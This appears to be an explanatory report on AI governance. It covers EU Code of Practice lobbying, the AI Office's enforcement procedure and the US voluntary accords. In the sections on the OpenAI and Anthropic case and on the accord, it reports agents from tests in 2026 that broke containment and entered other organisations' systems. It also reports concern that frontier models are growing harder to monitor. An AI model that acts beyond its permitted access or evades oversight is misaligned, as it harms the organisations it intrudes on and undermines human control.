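Google and Microsoft asked for discrimination to move to the second group. Corporate Europe Observatory saw the papers the two companies had sent to national governments and found that they made the request in identical words. It concludes that the rivals had coordinated. They may both have copied a text from a trade association, which would be a more ordinary form of coordination.

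The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) gave the companies what they wanted. It required a company to assess the risk of discrimination only if the company could reasonably foresee that its model would pose that risk, and only if the risk was specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. The same two conditions applied to threats to privacy, democratic processes and the environment. Dinah van der Geest of the free-expression group Article 19 objected that the developers themselves would decide what was foreseeable.

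The chairs gave a legal reason for the change. The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Discrimination doesn't fit this definition well, because even a simple program can reject job applicants on the basis of race. The chairs called the risks they had removed serious but thought other rules dealt with them better, including the EU's data protection law and the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses.

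That argument has some force, but the same definition mentions harm to fundamental rights. The argument has also weakened now that the Digital Omnibus has delayed the high-risk rules that would cover a hiring tool.

Some criticism of the list of selected risks came from outside the usual two camps. Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly released models, had attended the provider workshops but wanted companies to concentrate on more immediate risks rather than try to predict the state of the technology years ahead. *EU AI Act*, its comments on the March draft, repeated an objection to the selected risks that the company had first made in November. The AI Office also had doubts, noting in the December draft that the definition of systemic risk had to be the same for every provider, whether or not it signed the Code, and that parts of the list might belong in official guidelines.

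After the March draft, civil society organisations wrote an open letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. They objected that measures against abuses of fundamental rights, child sexual abuse material and privacy violations would become voluntary. Eight current and former members of the European Parliament also wrote to her of their "great concern".

They got part of what they wanted. The final *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute hosts online, sets out a process that every signatory with a systemic-risk model must follow. The company must list possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, drawing on examples that include discrimination, privacy, the environment and child sexual abuse material. It then analyses the nature and sources of each risk and decides which are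 systemic.

Developers therefore had to consider discrimination again, but it did not return to the fixed list. A developer can still conclude that the risk isn't specific to advanced capabilities and assess it no further. It can't do this for the four listed risks. For each of those, it must also define measurable levels of capability, including at least one that its model has not reached. For any other risk, it may use different criteria if such levels aren't suitable.

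The companies' request came before the March change and the letters came before the July one, so each side can claim a success, but the timing doesn't prove that either had influence. In their notes on the March draft, the chairs cite "stakeholder feedback" for most changes without saying whose, so a reader can't tell whether they moved discrimination because Google and Microsoft had asked or because the legal argument persuaded them.

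### Other objections and the replies

Civil society campaigners had long asked for a workshop of their own. In the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), the chairs said they planned extra sessions for civil society and for companies that build on the models. Van der Geest said that civil society got one at the end, and heard there that only minor changes were still possible. The broader risks returned to the text in July, which suggests that larger changes were still possible. By then Reporters Without Borders had walked out. Other groups stayed because they feared that the Code would be weaker without them, although they knew that their presence would lend it legitimacy.

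The Commission hired the consultancies Wavestone and Intellera and the think tank CEPS to support the drafting process. Corporate Europe Observatory found that all three had ties to developers. Wavestone had won a Microsoft partner award in late 2024. Intellera belonged to Accenture, which works closely with Amazon, Google and Microsoft. CEPS's paying members included the largest US technology companies.

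Insiders said that the consultants organised meetings, collected questions and reviewed or summarised written comments. Although these tasks don't include drafting, someone who condenses hundreds of submissions can affect which points the chairs notice. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators that such ties don't automatically amount to a conflict of interest, though they could be a political problem. The Commission did not answer the group's questions before publication, and Wavestone cited its customers' privacy. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reported in June that campaigners were taking the matter to the European Ombudsman.

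Writers and publishers objected to the procedure and the result. The European Writers' Council's *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025) called the process flawed and said it favoured the AI industry. The council's secretary general, Nicole Pfister Fetz, asked for a full list of participants and didn't get one, so she wrote down the names she saw on screen and looked them up afterwards to find allies.

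One participant from a non-profit said that the companies pushed hardest on copyright, and that their resistance to external evaluation was nothing by comparison. Early drafts would have had developers carry out "copyright due diligence" on datasets they obtained from others. Google and Microsoft argued that this reversed the burden of proof. In the March draft, developers only had to make "reasonable efforts" to obtain adequate information about such datasets, and a ban on uses of the model that infringe copyright became a promise of reasonable efforts to reduce the risk. The Commission said that the section kept its core measures in a simpler and clearer form, but the new wording also weakened them, since a company can make a reasonable effort and still fail. Signing the Code doesn't protect a developer from a copyright claim, however, because the courts still decide what copyright law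 requires.

Smaller companies had the same limited access to the meetings as civil society, and many worried that adapting someone else's model would make them responsible for the whole model. The chairs replied in the drafts that these companies should be responsible only for their own changes. In the final text, the chairs let small and medium-sized developers give less detail in their reports and ask the AI Office for help with some of the testing.

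They also assumed that only five to fifteen companies would have to follow the safety chapter. Soder and Prović compare this with about 33 models that already exceeded the Act's computing threshold. One company can have several such models, so the mismatch is smaller than it looks. Still, the chairs warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years and urged the Commission to update the threshold.

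In a confidential paper, Meta called the December draft "regulatory overreach". Project DISCO, a blog run by the technology trade association CCIA, said that the drafting had gone off track early on. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, an industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, complained that the rules were too prescriptive. It also objected that the working groups were "led by members of civil society", though the leaders were a panel of experts that the Commission had picked.

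The Commission replied that the Code creates no obligations and only helps companies meet the ones they already have under the Act. This is formally right, but a company that chooses another way to comply has to persuade the AI Office that its method is good enough, so the wording of the Code matters even to developers who don't sign.

The chairs also made concessions. Between December and March they removed numerical performance indicators, a requirement to re-evaluate models every six months and the duty to monitor a model after its retirement. Companies would have to publish their safety frameworks and model reports only where necessary to assess or reduce risk. But after several participants called 12 months inadequate for keeping records related to serious incidents, the chairs extended the period to 36 months. They also required companies to work out at least one scenario for how each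 risk could lead to harm.

### Approval and signatures

Before the Code could have legal value, the AI Office and the AI Board had to assess whether it was adequate, meaning whether a developer that followed it would meet the Act's duties. In August 2025, the Commission and the Board confirmed that it was adequate, according to EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice*. The Commission may also give a code "general validity" across the EU through a separate legal act.

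A developer that signs can show compliance by following the Code, and the AI Office focuses on checking whether it does. The Commission says this means less paperwork and more legal certainty than proving compliance another way. But the March draft stated that following the Code was not conclusive evidence of compliance.

For the first year, the AI Office would also treat signatories that had not immediately carried out all their commitments as acting in good faith, and would not accuse them of breaking the law. This leniency ended on 2 August 2026, and fines can now reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

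The large companies waited to see the final text before committing themselves. A day after publication, Meta and Google had not decided and OpenAI was still studying the document, Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models, sector's major players* reported. OpenAI and Mistral were on board within a week. By April 2026 the European Commission listed 28 companies that had signed the whole Code:

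- **Large US technology companies:** Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and ServiceNow.
- **Other well-known model developers:** Aleph Alpha, Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Mistral AI and OpenAI.
- **Smaller or less familiar signatories:** Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Almawave, Bria AI, Cyber Institute, Domyn, Dweve, Euc Inovação Portugal, Fastweb, Humane Technology, Lawise, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, re-inventa, Virtuo Turing and WRITER.

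xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta, Apple and Hugging Face, all of which had been on the invitation list for the provider workshops, were not among the signatories, and neither were large Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. A seat in the workshops did not oblige a company to accept the text it had helped to shape.

The AI Office has promised to review the Code at least every two years, so the first review is due by July 2027. The chairs asked that independent experts and other interested groups take part, but said the review need not be as thorough as the original drafting.

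## How the EU AI Office questions and supervises developers

Developers' duties under the AI Act began in August 2025, but for the first year the AI Office could not force anyone to answer questions. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test models and seek fines. It sent its first formal information requests three weeks later. By early December it was assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had entered other organisations' systems.

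### A year without enforcement powers

The duties apply to far more companies than the few that build frontier models. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* explains that, under the Commission's guidelines, a model counts as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10^23 operations. The computing threshold for systemic risk is 100 times higher. A fairly small developer can therefore have to give the office technical documentation and a copyright policy without facing the heavier rules.

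Mätzler calls that first year's supervision "very cooperative" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's firm represents providers of general-purpose models, so this is the view from the companies' side, but it fits the leniency the AI Office had promised the Code's signatories. Companies could spend the year working out whether their models met the criteria, writing the documentation and appointing a representative.

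The Signatory Taskforce was one place for this cooperation. The European Commission publishes the group's rules of procedure and member list in a document called the Vademecum. The taskforce's discussions make the Code more predictable but also give the companies a say in the standard that the office will later hold them to. Because the taskforce is made up of signatories, it excludes Meta, which did not sign the Code, and the civil society groups that took part in the drafting.

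In July 2025, *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission would rely on alerts from the Scientific Panel, a group of outside experts, until its own enforcement powers began. But the Commission didn't appoint the panel until 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026), so there was no panel to raise alerts for ten of the twelve months before those powers began.

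News of the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents came out just before the end of the year in which the Commission could only advise developers. On 31 July, two days before that year ended, senior Commission officials said that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026).

### What reaches the office

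The office gets most of its information about a model from the company that built it. The Act requires documentation, notices and incident reports, and the Code adds safety reports and a standard form for the documentation.

In August 2026 the office opened three channels for others to give it information, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Anyone can file a complaint about AI systems that the office supervises. Companies that build products on someone else's model can report its provider. People who work with a provider can use a secure whistleblower tool.

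The whistleblower tool, which the Code's safety chapter called for, could matter a great deal because an employee may know about an incident that the company left out of its report. But a developer's US staff would probably not be protected by EU law if they used it, and California's statute doesn't cover reports to EU authorities.

### The Scientific Panel and its alerts

The panel has 60 members, who serve for two years in a personal capacity. Most are academics, and the rest come from public bodies, independent research and civil society, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. No country may have more than three nationals on the panel. The members chose Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair. Yoshua Bengio, who helped lead the drafting of the Code, is also a member.

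The panel advises the office on how to classify and evaluate models. Its most distinctive power is to issue a "qualified alert" under Article 90 of the AI Act if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The panel must give its reasons and describe the facts. The Commission then informs the AI Board and decides whether to investigate.

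An alert from the scientific panel can speed up an investigation. To check compliance, the office may evaluate a model only if the documents and answers it has gathered are insufficient, so it must first send questions and wait for replies. It may also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert, without having to show that the information it gathered was insufficient. The panel can't question a company itself, but it can ask the Commission to request information the panel needs for its work.

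### From voluntary disclosure to a fine

The Act lists the Commission's powers, and a separate law sets out much of the procedure. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* reported that the Commission published a draft of that law in March 2026 and asked for comments. Developers could therefore respond to the rules for their own examination. The final text, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), took effect on 10 August.

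| Step | What officials can do | What the company can contest |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary disclosure | Read what the company chooses to send | Nothing, since it can withhold what it likes |
| Information request | Demand documents and answers by a deadline | The deadline, the need for a question, and any disclosure of its business secrets |
| Model evaluation | Demand access to the model and appoint outside experts | The access decision, in court, and the experts' independence or competence |
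| Formal proceedings | Send the company preliminary findings | The findings, in writing, after seeing the file |
| Corrective measures | Tell the company to comply, reduce a risk or withdraw the model | The need for the measure, including by offering commitments of its own |
| Fine | Charge up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The decision and the amount, before the EU's Court of Justice |

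When the AI Office requests information from a company, it must state the legal basis and purpose of the request and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the company before sending the request. The company can ask for more time, with reasons, before the deadline passes. It can also argue that a question goes beyond what the office needs to assess compliance, but it can be fined if it refuses to answer.

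A model evaluation is far more intrusive. The Commission can ask for the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), its source code and the infrastructure it runs on, with as much access as the company's own employees have. It can also make the company switch off any logging of what the evaluators do, so that the company can't see which weaknesses they are looking for. In its April comments on the draft, the Future of Life Institute (2026) had stressed how much evaluators' access affects the rigour of their work and others' confidence in it.

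Companies have some protection at this stage. The Commission must specify in a formal decision what access it wants, on what conditions and by when. The company can challenge that decision in the EU courts, though suing doesn't automatically suspend it. The company can also object to an outside expert, but its objection alone will remove the expert only if it proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert fails the Act's criteria. A weak test would have let companies stall an evaluation by objecting to one expert after another.

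The Commission can do all of this before it opens formal proceedings, which it needs to open only if it is considering a fine. Once the Commission has sent its preliminary findings, the company gets every document they mention, with other parties' secrets removed. The company's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the rest of the file unredacted, except for officials' internal papers and those of bodies such as the Scientific Panel. The company then has at least 21 days to reply in no more than 50 pages, not counting annexes of evidence. That is tight for a dispute about how a model behaved over weeks of testing, and much of the technical argument will probably end up in the annexes.

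In an emergency, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. There must be an apparent breach of the Act and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. The procedural law does not provide for a hearing beforehand, although EU law gives the company a general right to be heard.

Corrective measures may cost a company more than a fine would. Lucilla Sioli, the AI Office's director, told members of the European Parliament that in extreme cases the Commission may restrict a model's availability in Europe, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*. A company can try to avoid this by offering commitments, which the Commission can make binding before closing the case. The Commission can reopen the case if the company breaks its commitments or if the decision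 to close it relied on misleading information.

*EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of a company's turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage therefore sets the cap for companies with turnover above €500 million, including the largest developers. The Commission must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently. It has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine, but every information request restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years.

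### The first requests

The office sent its first requests on 24 August 2026. Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information" and that providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions. More than 30 companies received one, according to a Reuters interview with Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen, which Dunya News published as *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026). Virkkunen did not name the companies but confirmed that some were Chinese. The 7% of turnover that Reuters gave as the maximum fine applies to banned AI practices, not to breaches of the model rules.

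Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that week that the questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Some providers received no questions. Virkkunen explained that the Commission had already been in close dialogue with certain developers in recent months, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

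Informal questioning saves paperwork, but it carries weaker legal consequences. Under the AI Act, a company can be fined for a misleading reply to a formal information request, but there is no equivalent penalty for a misleading statement in an informal meeting. If the office does not send formal requests to the developers it talks to most, its evidence about them will be its least reliable, even though it thinks it knows them best.

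### The OpenAI and Anthropic case

During tests in the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent entered the systems of Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model entered those of three other organisations. OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face incident under the AI Act, Euractiv reported. Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The office judged them insufficient and sent information requests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

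Virkkunen spoke about the requests twice in October. On 9 October she opened a special meeting of the Scientific Panel, which the Commission had called to discuss models escaping human control. She said the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world and covered three topics (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). One was security, including whether companies run their models in environments the models can't break out of.

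On 14 October, at a summit in Dublin, she listed the topics as "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". She said the Commission was ready to take all necessary steps to make companies follow the Act. She named no company in the speech, but Euronews linked it to OpenAI and Anthropic the same day. Two days earlier, Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) had reported that the Commission was demanding answers from both.

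The three topics are general enough to put to any frontier developer. The later questions were specific to the incidents, and panel members helped to write them. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, a notice from November, and to a report summarised by Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission asked the two companies:

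- about every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether or not it was already public
- whether any of the incidents had affected the EU
- what they had since changed in their risk assessments and their safety and security practices
- about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor

Asking about every instance puts the most pressure on the companies. They chose which incidents to describe in the documents they volunteered, but they can be fined for an incomplete reply if they leave one out of a formal response. To learn that an incident is missing, the office may still depend on a whistleblower or on one of the organisations whose systems an agent entered.

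As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission was preparing proceedings and could open them that month or in January, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent information requests and was assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic.

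### Does the Act cover testing?

The companies' best defence may be that the Act does not apply. Article 2 excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it reaches the market, and both incidents happened during tests. Stanciuc notes that legal experts raised this point in October. The exclusion lets a laboratory try out ideas without first filing paperwork with EU regulators. It would protect only successful tests if the Commission could apply the full Act whenever a test went wrong.

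Virkkunen disagrees, and told Reuters on 9 October that the legislation covers a model's entire lifecycle. Article 55 gives her some support, since it requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. Providers can also be required to notify the Commission of a very large model during training, so the Act covers some activity before release. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

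A developer could answer that Article 55 describes which risks to consider, not when the duty begins. On this reading, a company must consider the risks from a model's development by the time it sells the model, but has no duties while the model is still in the laboratory. The notification rule, which expressly applies earlier, would then be an exception.

The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data. An agent that enters another company's systems is in the real world, but a company that meant to keep it inside a closed environment was not running such a trial, and it would be odd to treat the agent's accidental escape as one.

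The answer may depend largely on which models the companies were testing. The exclusion covers only activity before a model reaches the market, so it gives little protection if the agent ran on a model customers could already use. If the model was unreleased but went on sale later, the Commission can argue that the company had to take the incident into account in its risk assessment. The Commission's case is weakest if the model was never released. The answer could therefore differ between the two companies, and if either contests a fine, the Court of Justice will make the final decision.

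OpenAI's notification does not settle whether the Act required it to report the incident, since a company may report as a precaution without accepting that it had to. But the notification does make it harder to argue later that nobody could have thought the Act applied, which would matter if the Commission had to prove negligence.

### Can the office judge the answers?

The AI Office has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that Virkkunen gave these figures in reply to a question from a member of the European Parliament. Virkkunen also said that most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The unit can also call on ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which Anthropic has offered access to its Mythos model.

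Forty people is not many to review replies from more than 30 companies, though most of those companies probably have to answer questions only about documentation and copyright. If the Code is right that five to fifteen companies must follow its safety chapter, the unit has roughly three to eight people for each. That is enough to read a safety report closely and notice an evasive answer, but far fewer than a frontier developer can assign to writing the report.

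The office has also brought in outside experts. Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor who works on verifying and controlling AI systems, became its Lead Scientific Adviser in the summer of 2026 and supports its testing and evaluation of models. The Scientific Panel includes people who have tested frontier models themselves. But its members advise the office alongside their other jobs, and at their meeting on 23 November they were still working out the scope of their first projects.

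Some of the most experienced testers have worked with the companies. Marius Hobbhahn, a panel member, co-founded Apollo Research, which has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic. Before appointing an outside expert to evaluate a model, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with a model provider over at least the previous 12 months. This rule guards against evaluators who depend on developers for business, but applying it strictly would exclude many of the people who know the work best.

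Checking developers' answers is harder than understanding them. Uuk summarises an open letter from the think tanks The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The signatories pointed out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, such as those about computing power and test results, and to be ready to escalate from information requests to evaluations, fines and removal from the market.

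The Commission says it has so far only sent requests in the OpenAI and Anthropic case, so it has not yet used its power to examine a model directly. Even with full access to a model, it might not learn what happened in the summer. For that it would need the records of the original tests, most of which the companies hold.

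## How the White House negotiates voluntary commitments

The White House has no binding federal law to enforce, so it mostly has to ask developers for promises. In 2026 President Trump's officials negotiated two sets. One is a framework for showing new models to the government, which grew out of a June executive order. The other is the accord on safety controls that six companies signed in September.

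### Pledges, an order and its repeal

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration to test their models before release, partly with outside experts, and to share what they learned about the risks. The administration treated the pledges as a first step. It announced at the same time that it was preparing an executive order and would pursue bipartisan legislation, according to AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) records that eight more companies made commitments that September.

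President Biden signed the order at the end of October 2023, and the Federal Register published it as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). He used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence, to make developers of the largest models report their training plans and safety test results. The legislation never followed, and Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

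Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which told officials to write an AI Action Plan. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published in the Federal Register, still cited that order in December. The White House invited public comments on the plan until mid-March 2025, received just over 10,000, and posted them online. Officials consulted far fewer people for the 2026 agreements.

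### The order Trump pulled in May

In the spring of 2026 Anthropic held back its Mythos model from general release because hackers could have used it to attack critical infrastructure. Officials from several agencies then spent weeks negotiating an order under which developers could submit their most advanced models to national security agencies before release. Kahn (2026) reports in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that the officials briefed the leading companies on it, and that at least two, Anthropic and OpenAI, said they supported it. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the White House reportedly shared a draft with industry representatives on the evening of 19 May, less than two days before the planned signing.

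Executives were already travelling to Washington for the ceremony on 21 May when Trump called it off. "I didn't like certain aspects of it," he told reporters, adding that he didn't want to get in the way of the US lead over China. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that between the previous evening and that morning he had spoken with Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive; Elon Musk of xAI; and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI adviser until March.

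Sacks had attended official briefings on the order that week and reportedly indicated that he wouldn't oppose it. He then told Trump that voluntary vetting would become licensing in practice and slow releases, and that a later administration could easily make it mandatory. Semafor reported that the opponents also won over officials at the National Economic Council and staff in the vice president's office, who wanted AI to develop as fast as possible.

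A week earlier, the council's own director, Kevin Hassett, had leaned toward the opposite approach, suggesting a system like the Food and Drug Administration's review of new medicines. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, rebuked him on social media. Agencies were also fighting over who would test the models.

The three callers may have had less influence than the timing suggests. A source told Axios that the order was delayed mainly because Trump "just hates regulation", in which case they were pushing a president who was already reluctant. But the companies that supported the order had learned of its contents through official briefings and had good reason to think the matter was settled, and their competitors were still able to stop it by phoning the president.

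### What changed by 2 June

Trump signed a revised version in private on 2 June. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) calls the May draft "nearly identical". *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, identifies two notable differences. The signed order cut the period of government access from up to 90 days to up to 30, and added the Secretary of Commerce to the officials whom the responsible agencies must consult.

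| Objection to the May draft | Who raised it | The order signed in June |
|---|---|---|
| Ninety days is too long | Some industry officials, who wanted 14 | Up to 30 days |
| Voluntary vetting would amount to licensing | Sacks | The same ban on mandatory licensing as in the May draft |
| A later administration could make vetting mandatory | Sacks | No new safeguard |
| The Treasury lacks the expertise to lead on software vulnerabilities | A technology industry source quoted by Axios | The Treasury still leads the clearinghouse for finding and fixing them |
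| Companies might be unable to share a model with allied governments for their own tests | The same source | No mention of allied governments |

The opponents gained little beyond a shorter window. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, called the result "a minor win for the tech industry". He thought Sacks had prevailed on the delay but lost overall, because Trump still signed practically the same document.

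The shorter window is a smaller concession than it looks. The draft wording that Lennett quotes made 90 days of access the maximum, though some reports described it as the minimum. The new limit of 30 days is also a maximum, and it counts back from the day the developer gives the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. If the developer lets those partners use the model for two months before selling it to the public, the government could see it three months before the public does.

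Developers cannot use the order itself to enforce its protections for confidentiality and intellectual property, because the White House included a standard clause under which the order creates no rights enforceable against the government. A developer worried about officials leaking its model would need a separate contract or have to rely on other laws.

Developers may gain commercially from taking part. *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, advice to clients from the law firm Morrison Foerster, suggests that companies that engage early may help to choose the trusted partners and build credibility with national security agencies. Helping to choose the partners is useful because a developer would like its own customers to be among the first to get a powerful model.

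Critics of the signed order disagreed about what was wrong with it. Senator Bernie Sanders said it was voluntary and did "almost nothing to protect Americans". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, saw it as a win for the "military-industrial complex". He warned that open-ended orders like this one give officials more ways to control how companies develop AI, and perhaps what their models can output.

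### The framework nobody outside could read

Agencies had until 1 August to design the framework "with AI developers", in the order's words. The order gave no role to independent researchers, civil society or the public. On 3 August an official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House arranged to discuss it with industry the next day. By 10 September it hadn't published the text.

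There is good reason to keep the National Security Agency's tests classified. If the agency published them, a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold, and foreign governments would learn what American officials can detect.

But that doesn't justify withholding the procedure. Outsiders can't tell what a developer must submit, which officials can use the model or how they choose the trusted partners. The choice of partners matters to companies that build products on other firms' models, because it may determine when they get a new model. Morrison Foerster advised such companies to monitor how the government and developers define and select partners, which is hard without the text. Smaller developers, who may not have been at the August meeting, would also need to know how to take part.

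Some large companies were also uneasy about the lack of clear rules. In July, Fortune quoted Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, describing Washington's AI policy as "regulation without transparent or complete rules".

### The accord of 29 September

The idea for the accord came from a company. In late September, Zuckerberg sat next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, first reported that their conversation led to the accord. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, draws on Gold's article and a later one in Politico for the rest of the account. Zuckerberg discussed some principles with Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and sent round a draft before a White House lunch on 29 September. Huang gathered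 support among the guests.

All of this comes from unnamed sources, and Meta declined to comment to Politico. But Politico's five sources confirmed Gold's account, and two of them said that Huang and administration officials had helped shape the text. The head of a company wrote this draft and officials commented on it, whereas outside experts drafted the EU's Code of Practice and companies commented. Meta had refused to sign the EU code.

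Trump signed the accord with Huang, Zuckerberg, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Musk, whose xAI is now part of SpaceX. On the same day, Trump also signed an executive order that made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI in official documents. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) describes the two documents as separate. The order explains the accord's full title, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

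The accord is one page long, plus a page of signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should establish:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. This includes cyber, biological and chemical risks. It should also make sure that its models don't hack into other systems in unintended ways.
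2. **An internal team.** Its members check that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems they find.
3. **An external auditor or evaluator.** Someone independent of the company assesses whether the controls are working.
4. **A committee of the board.** Independent directors receive reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and ensure that the company fixes any problems.

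The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of the four measures in some form or had promised to. External testing, for example, was among the commitments of July 2023. The line of responsibility up to the board is newer. The passage on hacking is a response to the summer's incidents, which by then involved Meta as well as OpenAI and Anthropic.

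OpenAI's experience shows why it matters who receives the reports. While the executives were in Washington, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). An internal team of the kind in the second layer would not have helped if its warnings had gone to the same executives. Directors who received the warnings themselves could at least have asked why nobody had acted.

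The accord has no penalties or timetable. A company that breaks it risks bad publicity and the president's displeasure. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive the public, which could in principle include one that advertises a safety promise and ignores it. But a phrase such as "robust internal controls" is so broad that the commission would struggle to prove a breach.

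Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch. The companies can't have objected to voluntary commitments in general, since both had made them in July 2023 and had signed all of the EU's Code.

### The task force and its deadlines

On the day of the accord, Trump said he would name about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise" and would consult industry before choosing someone to oversee it. On 4 October he announced the Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force, to be led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). The task force had 120 days to report on the technology's risks and opportunities. Judging by the headline of Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'*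 (2026), it was also supposed to prevent "overregulation". A body with both jobs could easily end up opposing rules that its own findings support.

The SI Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, which started the 120 days, as Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reports. Its time therefore runs out in mid-February 2027. It commissioned a report from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology on three areas:

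- cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure
- biosecurity and other uses of AI that can serve both good and harmful ends
- control of models and accountability for them

Officials from the SI Force, which Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton chairs, met the six signatories on 3 December. His three vice-chairs attended, along with the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. That evening the White House posted the companies' commitments on one of its social media accounts. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates.

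| Part of the accord | Commitment made in December | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Internal team | Form a team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Hire one | 31 December 2026 |
| Internal controls | Have minimum internal standards in place for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
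| Board committee | Aim to hold a meeting to review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

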